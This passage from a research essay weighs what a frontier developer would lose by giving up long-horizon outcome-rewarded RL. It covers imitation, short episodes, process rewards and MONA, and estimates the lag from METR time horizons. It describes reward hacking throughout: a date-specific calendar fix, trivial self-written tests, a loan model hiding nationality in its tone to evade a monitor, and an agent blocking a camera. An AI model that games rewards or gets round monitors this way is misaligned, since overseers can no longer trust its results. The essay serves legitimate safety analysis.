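which grows roughly with the square of the length of the episode. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a 40-step task has at most 8.2 spoiled steps on average and an 80-step task at most 32.4. If the student could recover immediately from every mistake, the figures would be only 0.4 and 0.8.

Real coding agents do better than this worst case because they can undo edits and because a teacher's recordings often include some mistakes and repairs. But Zhu and colleagues found that RL mainly taught their agent to recover from errors, which suggests the problem matters in practice.

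One remedy is to let the student make its own mistakes while the teacher shows it what to do next. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted an older method that does this, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger). At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of the turns falls as training continues. Whichever one acts, the student trains on the action the teacher would choose. The total error then grows in proportion to the task's length rather than the square of its length, provided that the teacher can recover easily from the student's mistakes.

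On-policy distillation is a related method in which the student takes every action. The teacher gives its own probability for each token that the student wrote, and the token gets the weight

$$w = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_{\text{student}}}.$$

If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the weight is +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. With the probabilities reversed, the weight is −1.1. The student therefore gets feedback on every token of its own attempt, whereas an outcome reward gives it one number at the end. The method works badly if a weak student fails so early that the teacher mostly scores attempts that can no longer succeed. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide.

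Li and colleagues compared these methods from the same starting models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. DAgger-style training scored 27.3% and 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and on-policy distillation scored 23.4% and 26.2%. Ordinary imitation and RL with outcome rewards both did worse. However, the RL run used only 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, compared with 2,338 for the DAgger method. RL also works least well on small models, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

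A restricted developer could use DAgger or on-policy distillation, since neither needs an outcome reward. But both methods make the developer more dependent on a teacher, because the teacher has to respond well in every situation the student gets into.

### Keeping only the successes

Developers can also bring outcome rewards back into imitation by choosing which runs to imitate. Li and colleagues point out that imitation and RL can both be written as making actions more likely according to a weight $w$. In plain imitation, $w = 1$ for every recorded action, and in RL, $w$ is the advantage. A developer who keeps only the runs that pass their tests in effect sets $w = R$, where $R$ is 1 for passing runs and 0 for failing ones. If the model produced the recorded runs itself, as in the first stage of Golubev and colleagues' experiment, this is close to a simple round of RL.

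Imitation also shares RL's safety problem. The calendar repair that works only for the date in the test would pass the filter and become an example for the student to copy. Yang and colleagues recorded 17,906 attempts and kept the 36% that succeeded as possible training data. Any trick that helped the teacher pass would be more common among those than among the rest. Ludwig and colleagues delete the later history of each project before the teacher starts, so that it can't look up the official repair. That closes one loophole, but developers have to anticipate each one, just as in RL.

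A developer may lose little by dropping this filter. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between strictly checked, loosely checked and unchecked runs in sets of up to 7,400, although they repeated each experiment only three times and could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. Ludwig and colleagues reached 62.2% without removing failed runs from their second stage. But Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model learned more from 1,000 successful runs than from a larger unfiltered set.

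A failed run can still be useful because it shows how a competent agent reads an instruction, navigates a project and turns a plan into an edit. Shen and colleagues suggest that checking the runs may become necessary once the student has learned these skills. Unfiltered imitation also works only if the teacher was competent.

### Who paid for the teacher?

Shen and colleagues estimate that matching the score of an earlier RL-trained agent costs 26 times less with their method than with RL. The estimate includes the cost of running the teacher, GLM-4.6, but not the cost of training it. The low cost of training the R1 students likewise excludes the large-scale RL that their teacher had needed. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also described using RL on agent tasks to train DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, the teachers used to reach the two highest scores in the table.

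So these experiments measure what it takes to catch up with an outcome-trained agent, but not what it would take to do without one. If every developer adopted the restriction, students could still learn from existing teachers, but nobody would be training better teachers by RL.

Students rarely do much better than their teachers. In the best case that Shen and colleagues report, a student was trained on 8,000 runs from a single project, Sympy, a software library for algebra. It solved 51.1% of the 75 Sympy problems, compared with 48.9% for its teacher, a difference of fewer than two problems and within the noise. Making the student bigger may not help much either. Ludwig and colleagues used the same teacher for students of three sizes, which scored 52.7% with 7 billion parameters, 60.8% with 14 billion and 62.2% with 32 billion. The gains shrank as the students grew, and the largest was still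 more than seven points behind its teacher. They also warn that students probably inherit their teacher's systematic errors.

### What could a frontier developer copy?

A developer that adopted the restriction tomorrow could most easily get recorded runs from the agents it had already trained with outcome rewards, then train its next pretrained model to imitate those runs. That would probably preserve most of the older agents' ability, so the developer might lose little at first but more as unrestricted rivals improved. But the new model could also learn the older agents' reward hacking, which the restriction was meant to prevent.

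Copying a rival's model is harder. Open-weight models are available to everyone but lag behind the best closed ones, and the companies that sell closed models often hide the full reasoning. When Shen and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning from 4,200 runs and left only its commands, the student's score fell from 41.0% to 23.0%.

A developer could also train a model to imitate its own runs, but copying its average behaviour would teach it nothing new, so the developer would need a way to pick out the better runs. If the developer picks them by their results, the training again depends on outcomes, and if an overseer picks them by how sensible each step looks, the method becomes a kind of process reward.

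The remaining source of recorded runs is people. They have produced a huge supply of finished work, and Zhao and colleagues began with 6 million proposed code changes from public projects. But these records mostly show the programmer's final change. They leave out the searches, the failed edits and the reasons for trying something else, which are what a model most needs to learn long tasks. To capture those, a developer would have to pay programmers to work inside an agent's scaffold and explain their thinking.

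A frontier developer could afford to pay programmers to record short repairs with commentary. If a programmer costs $100 an hour and takes an hour per repair, a collection as large as the one Zhao and colleagues used would cost about $7 million. Each recording would cost roughly 190 times the 52 cents that Shen and colleagues estimate for a SWE-smith recording by Claude, but the total isn't much money for a company that trains frontier models.

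Longer tasks would cost much more to record. Some of the system-building jobs in the experiment by Mehta and colleagues would take an expert up to 400 hours, so one recording could cost $40,000 at the same rate. Ten thousand recordings of that length would cost $400 million and occupy about 2,000 people for a year. Few people are qualified to demonstrate the hardest security or research work, and most of them already have other jobs. A model trained on their recordings would also work at about their level. Brandes would count that as a safety advantage, but it would put the developer behind any rival whose agents had learned to outperform people.

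People could correct the agent's own runs, taking the teacher's role in DAgger. If a programmer needed a minute to judge each action, a forty-action repair would take forty minutes, which would cost little less than recording the whole repair. To lower the cost, the developer would have to ask for help only at the few points where the agent was likely to go wrong. Customers already provide some corrections like this when they interrupt a coding agent, but they provide the fewest on the long unattended jobs where the agent most needs them.

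## Can short episodes or process rewards replace it?

Short episodes can replace a good part of long-horizon RL on ordinary software repairs. A model whose RL covered only single steps has solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 61.4% that Song and colleagues reached with long-horizon RL. However, the single-step model had to write forty candidate repairs for each problem. There is less evidence for process rewards. They have beaten outcome rewards in mathematics and in writing long reports, but the clearest experiments on agents use small models and artificial tasks. Process rewards also teach an agent only the moves its overseer can recognise as good.

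### Training the pieces of a repair

Developers usually split a software repair into finding the faulty file, writing the fix, and writing a test that exposes the bug. A program calls the model for each step in a fixed order, so the model never has to decide what to do next.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only to write the code change. The researchers selected fixes for reported bugs from about 11 million proposed code changes on GitHub. The model received the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about them and wrote a change. It scored −1 if the answer was badly formatted, and otherwise between 0 and 1 depending on how closely the text resembled the human programmer's change. Computing this reward didn't require running any code, so the researchers could use projects without setting them up to run.

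This reward would also discourage the cheat in the calendar example, because a line that works for only one date passes the test but looks nothing like the official repair. But a correct repair written differently would also score badly. The researchers also tried rewarding only exact matches, and the model learned much less because it almost never produced one.

The SWE-RL paper compared RL with imitation from the same starting model. Given the right files and one attempt, the original model repaired 5.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, the imitation-trained version 29.6% and the RL-trained version 34.8%. Much of the original model's trouble was formatting, since only 12.2% of its edits were formatted correctly. RL's 5.2-point advantage over imitation is more interesting, because the original model wrote the repair examples used for imitation training. A frontier developer with no stronger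 model to copy would be in a similar position.

In the full workflow, where the model also has to find the files, it solved 41.0% of the problems using 500 candidate changes per problem and 30 tests to choose among them. With 20 candidates, it solved 33.6%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI took the idea further in *Kimi-Dev*. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-72B on about 150 billion tokens of bug reports, code changes and synthetic examples, then trained it to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. After that, they used RL on two single-step tasks, writing code changes and writing tests. The model gets a reward of 1 for a change that passes the project's tests, or for a test that fails on the faulty code and passes once the official fix is applied.

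These are outcome rewards, but each episode is a single answer, so the restriction allows them.

Once trained, Kimi-Dev writes forty changes and forty tests for each bug and runs the tests against the changes. For each change, the workflow adds the fraction of previously failing tests that now pass to the fraction of previously passing tests that still pass, then submits the change with the highest total. Kimi-Dev reached 60.4% this way, compared with 48.0% using a single change and a single test.

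### From a fixed workflow to an agent

The researchers then turned Kimi-Dev into an agent that chooses its own actions. They trained it to imitate 5,016 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recorded for SWE-smith. Kimi-Dev reached 48.6%, compared with the 40.2% that a 32-billion-parameter model had reached after training on the same runs.

| Model | Training | Candidates per problem | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
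| SWE-RL, fixed workflow | short episodes | 500 | 41.0% |
| Kimi-Dev, fixed workflow | short episodes | 1 | 48.0% |
| Kimi-Dev, fixed workflow | short episodes | 40 | 60.4% |
| Kimi-Dev as an agent | short episodes, then imitation | 1 | 48.6% |
| Agent of Golubev and colleagues | imitation, then long-horizon RL | 1 | 39.0% |
| DeepSWE | long-horizon RL | 1 | 42.2% |
| Larger agent of Song and colleagues | imitation, then long-horizon RL | 1 | 61.4% |
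| Qwen3-Coder | several methods, including RL on agent tasks | 1 | 69.6% |

Kimi-Dev and the agent from Golubev and colleagues are both built on Qwen2.5-72B, and Kimi-Dev scores 9.6 points higher without any long-horizon RL. This gap does not by itself show that developers can do without such training, because Kimi-Dev also had the 150 billion extra tokens and a much stronger teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had very probably learned from outcome rewards on long tasks.

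To see which part of the training mattered, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the model on the same recordings: the original, the one with extra pretraining, the one that had also imitated R1, and the final one. Afterwards, the original solved about 39% of problems per attempt and the final version about 48%. The final version usually did best, but the version just before RL was mostly close behind, so RL on short episodes seems to have contributed only a small part of the nine-point gain. It may have helped more on long attempts, since the final version was still solving additional problems after 70 turns, while the original levelled off at around 50.

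Neither team presented short episodes as a permanent substitute. Wei and colleagues list the fixed workflow as a limitation of their method because it stops the model from learning through interaction. They planned to add long-horizon RL. The Kimi-Dev researchers describe their method as preparation for training an agent. Their experiment included no long-horizon RL, so it doesn't measure how much that would add.

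Software repair also suits a fixed workflow unusually well, because nearly every repair has the same stages. The calendar bug would still cause trouble, since the agent traced it to the stored time zone only after an edit elsewhere had broken three other tests. A workflow that chooses the file before making any edit has to guess the right one, although generating forty candidates gives it forty guesses. For one of the system-building jobs that would take an expert 400 hours, nobody could easily write down the stages in advance, and forty complete attempts would be expensive.

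### The negative alignment tax

With process rewards, the agent still chooses its own actions, but it is rewarded for its steps rather than the outcome. The best-known successes of this approach are in mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using mathematical word problems. Both led to similar rates of correct final answers, but feedback on steps did more to reduce faulty reasoning.

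Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI got a stronger result a year later on MATH, a set of harder problems. They trained one scoring model on judgments of individual steps and another on final answers. A language model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and each scoring model picked the one it scored highest. The step-trained model picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes this as a negative alignment tax, since the method that seemed safer also performed better.

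So the test was about choosing among finished solutions, and it did not show that rewarding a model for good steps teaches it to write better solutions than rewarding it for right answers. A restricted developer could use a good step scorer to choose among its agent's attempts, as Kimi-Dev uses its own tests. Using the scorer as a reward is harder, because the model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek reported no success with step-scoring models while developing R1.

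The result also may not extend to agents. A competent reader can tell whether a line of algebra follows from the previous one, but can't judge whether an agent was right to open a file until it becomes clear what the file was needed for.

### Does step feedback contain more information?

An outcome reward gives a model only one number to learn from for forty actions. Even so, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, outcome feedback needs more data than step feedback only by a factor that grows as a power of the task's length, not exponentially.

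The idea behind the proof is that totals reveal their parts if there are enough of them. Suppose runs containing steps A and B earn 5 in total, runs with A and C earn 3, and runs with B and C earn 4. Then A must be worth 2, B 3 and C 1, although nobody ever scored a single step. With real data, the learner looks for the step values whose sums best fit the recorded totals. It can then use those values in any algorithm that expects step rewards. When it uses them to predict how well a new policy (a way of choosing actions) will do, its error is at most roughly

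$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. All else equal, a task twice as long needs up to eight times as many runs for the same guarantee.

The guarantee weakens as $C$ grows. $C$ measures how well the recorded runs cover what the new policy would do, and it equals the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded runs did. In a board game, many different runs pass through the same position, which keeps $C$ manageable. A language-model agent's situation includes everything it has read and done so far, so a situation near the end of a task identifies the whole run. If the new policy is twice as likely as the recorded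 runs to make each of forty good choices, $C$ is at least $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, and the guarantee is almost useless.

The theorem also assumes that the step rewards are correct, but a real overseer makes mistakes. It weakens one argument for process rewards, that outcomes carry too little information to learn from, but it doesn't show that long tasks are easy to learn. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between the two methods in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

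### Scoring a report one section at a time

Practical algorithms seem to struggle with long tasks. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as tasks lengthen. Researchers have responded by adding feedback on individual steps.

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests section-level rewards on long reports. The model writes one section at a time from an outline, with the earlier text in its context. For each section it produces eight candidates. A Gemini model gives each one three scores from 0 to 5, for following the outline, fitting the earlier text and addressing the question, and their average is the reward. Training compares each candidate only with the other seven, which continue the same text. Under the outcome reward, a good section in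 a bad report gets the same penalty as the sections that made the report bad.

On a benchmark of research reports, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 35.9 out of 100 before training, 36.0 after training with outcome rewards and 38.8 after training with step rewards. Two smaller models gained 2.2 and 3.6 points more from step rewards than from outcome rewards. Training was also steadier with step rewards. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the outcome-rewarded run collapsed after about 80 rounds.

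This is a process reward that fully satisfies the restriction, because the judge scores each section before the next one exists. But the same Gemini model supplied the rewards and the main test scores, so the step-trained model may partly have learned to write what that judge scores highly. Chen and colleagues warn that training and evaluation may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. A second automatic judge ranked the methods in the same order. Human readers also preferred the step-trained model, giving it an average rank of 1.84, against 2.41 and 2.72 for the others. However, these averages add up to 6.97, when they would add up to 6 if every reader had ranked three reports strictly from first to third. Perhaps readers could declare ties, but the figures need an explanation before they can count as strong evidence.

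The length of each piece also mattered. In a separate test on the 8-billion-parameter model, reports in six pieces scored 37.0, but those in eight or ten scored 33.2 and 33.6, about the same as with the outcome reward.

Writing is also an easier case than most agent work, because a judge who reads one section of a report sees part of the final product. When an agent repairs software, the searches it runs don't appear in the finished code.

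### MONA

*MONA* is the most careful attempt to make process rewards work for safety. It comes from Google DeepMind, and Rohin Shah, who doubts that outcome rewards justify the worst fears about them, is its senior author. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary RL, the agent at step $i$ learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right],$$

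where $r_i$ is the immediate reward, the sum contains all the later rewards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much they count. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}.$$

The first term is again the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. An agent trained this way can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer approved of each step. It has no incentive to set up a trick that would earn reward ten steps later, because the later reward never affects the training of the current action.

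*MONA* reports tests in three artificial environments, each with an opportunity to cheat. In one, a Gemini model writes tests for a small programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. It earns one reward if the tests are correct and another if the program passes. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expect the same output, and then a program that did little more than produce that output. The MONA-trained model earned somewhat less measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough held-out tests.

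In the loan environment, the model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approves or rejects the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL got around the monitor by describing applicants of different nationalities in a different tone. For example, it made the same teacher's finances sound healthy if she was Welsh and worrying if she was English. The model trained with MONA made more wrong decisions by the environment's measure, but it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

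The remaining environment is a small grid where an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to park a block in front of the camera and score twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block, as intended, and gave up the second point. This required accurate approval scores, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already behaved well. When they added a lot of random error to the scores, an agent that looked only one step ahead could no longer do the task reliably.

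In all three environments, the reward that MONA gave up came from cheating, because the researchers had built the environments that way. Most training tasks for a coding agent also reward a lot of honest skill. The tests with language models had only two steps, so they are very weak evidence of how much performance MONA would lose on a forty-action repair. *MONA* acknowledges that the method may lose some performance, and gives AlphaGo's Move 37 as an example. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program made a move that an overseer would not have approved, because it looked like a blunder to experts, but it turned out to be brilliant.

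Before the Hugging Face attack, the researchers wrote that they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the harm those systems could do was limited.

### When the judge rejects the winning move

Suppose the agent repairing the calendar has just undone its failed edit. It can try another edit to the code that sends reminders, or set the computer's clock forward six months and run all the tests again. Changing the clock makes thirty more tests fail, which looks bad, but the failures have something in common, and an agent that notices it will find the badly stored time zone.

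Suppose the agent eventually repairs the bug 20% of the time after another edit and 60% of the time after changing the clock. Over enough attempts, outcome rewards will teach it to change the clock. The overseer doesn't see the point of changing the clock, so it gives that action an approval of 0.3 and gives another edit 0.7. Neither action earns an immediate reward, so only the approvals differ, and MONA teaches the agent to edit again. The agent then repairs the bug 20% of the time instead of 60%.

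Only the order of the approvals matters here. An overseer who gave the edit 0.30 and the clock 0.35 would be badly wrong about both chances of success but would still train the right action. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) proved a general version of this in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*. Training on step rewards is sure to preserve the best final behaviour if, in every situation the agent might face, every action that the step rewards rank highest also leads to the best expected outcome. If even one situation breaks this condition, the policy that is best by step rewards can differ from the one that is best by outcome.

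The researchers tested the condition on a guessing task in which an agent can pay for clues before it answers. The task is simple enough that they could calculate the best strategy exactly. A small model trained with outcome rewards came closest to that strategy. When they instead rewarded each step for its immediate progress, the model behaved more like a player who picks the single most helpful clue without planning further. A pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same difference.

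The planning returned when the researchers let later step rewards count towards earlier actions. The same thing happens in the calendar example. Suppose the overseer gives the action after the clock change 0.9, because by then the agent is visibly on the right track, and gives the action after the new edit 0.3. If later approval counts with weight $\gamma$, then changing the clock is worth $0.3 + 0.9\gamma$ and editing is worth $0.7 + 0.3\gamma$. Changing the clock is worth more once $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. In the guessing task, every one-step reward that the researchers tried broke the condition somewhere. When they gradually increased $\gamma$ with one of these rewards, the violations disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95.

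But that remedy gives up what made MONA safe, because an agent that earns credit for later approval has a reason to set up situations in which it will get approval, including by deception. The alternative is an overseer with enough foresight to see at once why changing the clock is useful. Wu and colleagues used hand-written judges without that foresight, so their one-step results are probably worse than those a good human overseer would produce. How much the restriction reduces performance in practice depends largely on how often good moves look bad to the overseer, which probably happens less in routine programming than in research.

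### Step rewards that come from outcomes

Developers can easily get foresight from outcomes. Suppose that, after the agent changes the clock, the developer lets a copy of the model finish the repair eight times and five of the attempts pass. The action then gets a score of 5/8, and nobody has to understand why it was a good idea. Jia and colleagues cite several methods that produce step scores from outcomes in roughly this way. They also prove that the right score of this kind, the action's advantage, leads to the best final policy. An action's advantage is how much better the expected result is after that action than after the policy's usual choice.

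These scores are often called process rewards, but they depend on how attempts end, so they do not satisfy the restriction considered here. The calendar fix that works for only one date would pass the tests in all eight continuations and earn a perfect score. *MONA* reports a test of such scores in the loan environment. The researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the results of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision, and the agent soon went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries.

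Outcomes can also influence process rewards indirectly. Suppose an overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will score. The traders may notice that its tone reveals the applicant's nationality and therefore predict a high score. The overseer sees the good forecast and approves the summary without learning that the forecast depends on this leak.

This affects any estimate of what developers would lose under the restriction. If a developer reports that process rewards matched outcome rewards on an agent task, the first thing to check is where the step scores came from. If they came from completed attempts, the training still relied on outcomes, so the result doesn't show that process rewards can replace them.

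### Using both

A restricted developer would probably combine the substitutes. It could train single skills in short episodes, as Kimi-Dev's developers did, use imitation to teach the model to link those skills, and rely on an overseer's approval to improve the order in which the model uses them.

The approval could be expensive. One round of training in the experiment by Golubev and colleagues produced up to 120,000 actions (300 × 10 × 40). At a minute per judgment and $100 an hour, judging them all would cost about $200,000. A developer would more likely train a model to imitate a sample of human judgments. This is much cheaper, but the agent can then learn single actions that the model wrongly scores highly, which MONA does not prevent.

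The developer could also ask for approval less often. *MONA* describes a version in which the agent learns from the real rewards of the next several steps, plus the overseer's evaluation of the resulting state. A coding agent might take ten actions, including running some tests, before the overseer judges the result. The overseer would then make one judgment instead of ten, and the agent could discover useful combinations of actions that no overseer had thought of, if they fit within ten steps.

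This compromise worked in the grid environment. With a poor overseer, an agent that looked one step ahead often failed, while one that looked somewhat further ahead did the task properly. An agent that looked further still learned to block the camera. However, the researchers could find the safe range in between because they already knew what the cheating would look like.

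## How large would the loss be for a frontier model?

A year after adopting the restriction, a frontier developer would probably be four to eighteen months behind an unrestricted rival. The range is wide because nobody has published the experiment that would narrow it, and every indirect estimate mixes the effect of long-horizon RL with that of other factors.

### The missing experiment

The experiment would train two copies of the same newly pretrained frontier model, one with long outcome-rewarded episodes and the other under the restriction. Both copies would need the same amount of compute, because a developer that gives up long episodes can use the compute it saves for something else, such as the extra pretraining that helped Kimi-Dev.

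If the restricted copy learns from recordings of an agent that learned from outcomes, the result has the same limit as the earlier imitation experiments, so a third copy should learn only from recordings of people. The researchers would then test all the copies on new tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to weeks. They would also check the successes for cheating, since a restricted copy that scores lower only because it cheats less has lost no useful ability.

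Developers probably already have some of the relevant data. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes historical data on model strength in pretraining and RL and training compute figures for many domains. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

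### Measuring progress in hours

To express a loss of ability as a lag, we need a measure of ability that rises fairly steadily over time. The usual choice is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times experts on its tasks, runs an agent on each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

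*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, compared with 165 days using the old tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

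These figures became harder to trust during 2026. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. METR (2026) then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the two extremes as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. This 24-fold difference is larger than any effect of the restriction considered below.

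METR's new measurements, published on 20 November and described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

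The tasks behind the doubling times above all have clear success criteria that a program can check, and outcome rewards are best suited to such tasks. A lag calculated from those doubling times therefore probably exaggerates the loss on work that is hard to score.

Progress on real work may also be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday research than METR's chart suggests. He finds that on OpenAI's own work, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted.

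### From lost reliability to lost months

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step of a task with probability $p$, and one failed step ruins the task. It finishes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, so it reaches even odds when

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}.$$

The horizon, meaning the task length an agent has a 50% chance of completing, is about 138 steps at 99.5% success per step, 69 at 99%, and 34 at 98%. An agent that fails on 2% of its steps instead of 0.5% would look nearly as good in a short demonstration, but its horizon would be about a quarter as long.

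If horizons double every $D$ months, a developer whose horizon is shorter by a factor of $k$ is $D \log_2 k$ months behind.

| Horizon shorter by a factor of | Lag with a 4-month doubling time | Lag with a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |

Slower progress makes the lag longer, because the restricted developer needs more time to make up the same loss. If Naam is right about real work, the lag is longer than the table shows.

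Comparing two actual models gives a rough check. Anthropic cites a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In January, METR revised its estimate for GPT-5, released six months earlier, to about three and a half hours. The frontier horizon therefore grew about 3.4-fold in six months, which fits the four-month doubling time better than the seven-month one.

A fourfold loss would be large compared with the usual gaps between developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

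In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simplification that roughly describes METR's data: an agent has the same chance of success at every step. If this held exactly, an agent with GPT-5's original 50% horizon of 137 minutes would succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks. The forum commenter tdko gives GPT-5's actual 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than this predicts, partly because tasks of the same length differ in other ways. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Agents can also undo mistakes, and experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is much of what RL teaches them.

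### What the open models imply

The same arithmetic converts the coding scores reported earlier into horizons. If the chance of success per step is constant, Song and colleagues' RL gain corresponds to a horizon 1.1 times as long, Golubev and colleagues' equal-context gain to one 1.5 times as long, and Mehta and colleagues' Terminal-Bench gain to one twice as long. With the more gradual curve that fits GPT-5, the factors become 1.2, 2.6 and 2.6. If horizons double every four months, the restriction would set developers back by between less than one month and about five and a half months.

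These estimates are probably too low for a frontier developer, which spends far more on RL and uses longer tasks. Song and colleagues also trained their model on recordings of strong agents, which an industry under this restriction would eventually stop producing, and Kimi had very probably already been through RL. The main bias in the other direction is that weak models such as Qwen2.5-72B gained a lot just by learning to format commands, which a frontier model wouldn't need long-horizon RL to do.

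### What OpenAI's releases imply

Another approach is to compare models that seem to share a pretrained base. Many outside analysts believe that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 on the base of GPT-4o, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. METR originally measured horizons of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 39 minutes for o1 and 92 minutes for o3. If the base was the same, later training and better use of tools lengthened the horizon about tenfold in eleven months.

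Most of that gain may not have come from long episodes. Much of o1's training seems to have used self-contained problems with checkable answers, which the restriction allows. OpenAI then used RL to teach o3 to use tools, so the 2.4-fold increase from o1 to o3 is a better guide to the effect of long episodes, though o3 also had more training on short problems.

The tenfold figure therefore overstates how much o3 gained from long-horizon RL. It may be too low for a late-2026 model, though, because developers have since trained on much longer tasks. A fourfold loss lies between the two figures, but the evidence for it is no stronger than for threefold or sixfold.

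### What the compute implies

How developers divide their compute also offers some evidence. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2, which included RL, used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. A few months earlier, xAI had presented Grok 4 as using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Even so, tdko's figures put Grok 4's horizon at 1 hour 50 minutes, only slightly longer than o3's.

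The share of training compute spent on RL is a poor measure of RL's value. A developer keeps spending until the last dollar on RL does about as much good as the last dollar on pretraining, but the early dollars may have done far more, so the loss could be large even if the share is small. The published totals also include RL on short problems, so they overstate how much developers spend on long episodes. The share is more useful for estimating how much compute a developer would free up by giving up long-horizon RL. If long-horizon RL took half of all training compute, the developer could double the compute it uses for the rest of training.

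In 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated the benefit more directly by asking how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. On some mathematics and science benchmarks, it would have needed roughly ten times as much. Epoch had earlier estimated that training compute at the frontier was growing at least fourfold a year, while better algorithms made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. At those rates, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, so a tenfold loss equals about eleven months of progress. Doubling the compute used for everything else would recover about three of those months.

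This estimate also measures something slightly different from what a restricted developer would lose. Reasoning training mostly used short problems, so the developer could keep much of the tenfold gain. Some of that gain also comes from the extra compute reasoning models use to write much longer answers. But the benchmarks contained no long agent tasks, where long-horizon RL should matter most. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the improvements they examined after pretraining, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds, were each worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. A restricted developer could keep many of those as well.

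### How much can a model learn from one bit?

Ord gives a reason to expect a smaller loss. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he argues that RL supplies between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

Suppose the agent writes 50,000 tokens while repairing the calendar bug, and passes a quarter of the time. Learning whether it passed provides at most

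$$-0.25\log_2 0.25 - 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.81$$

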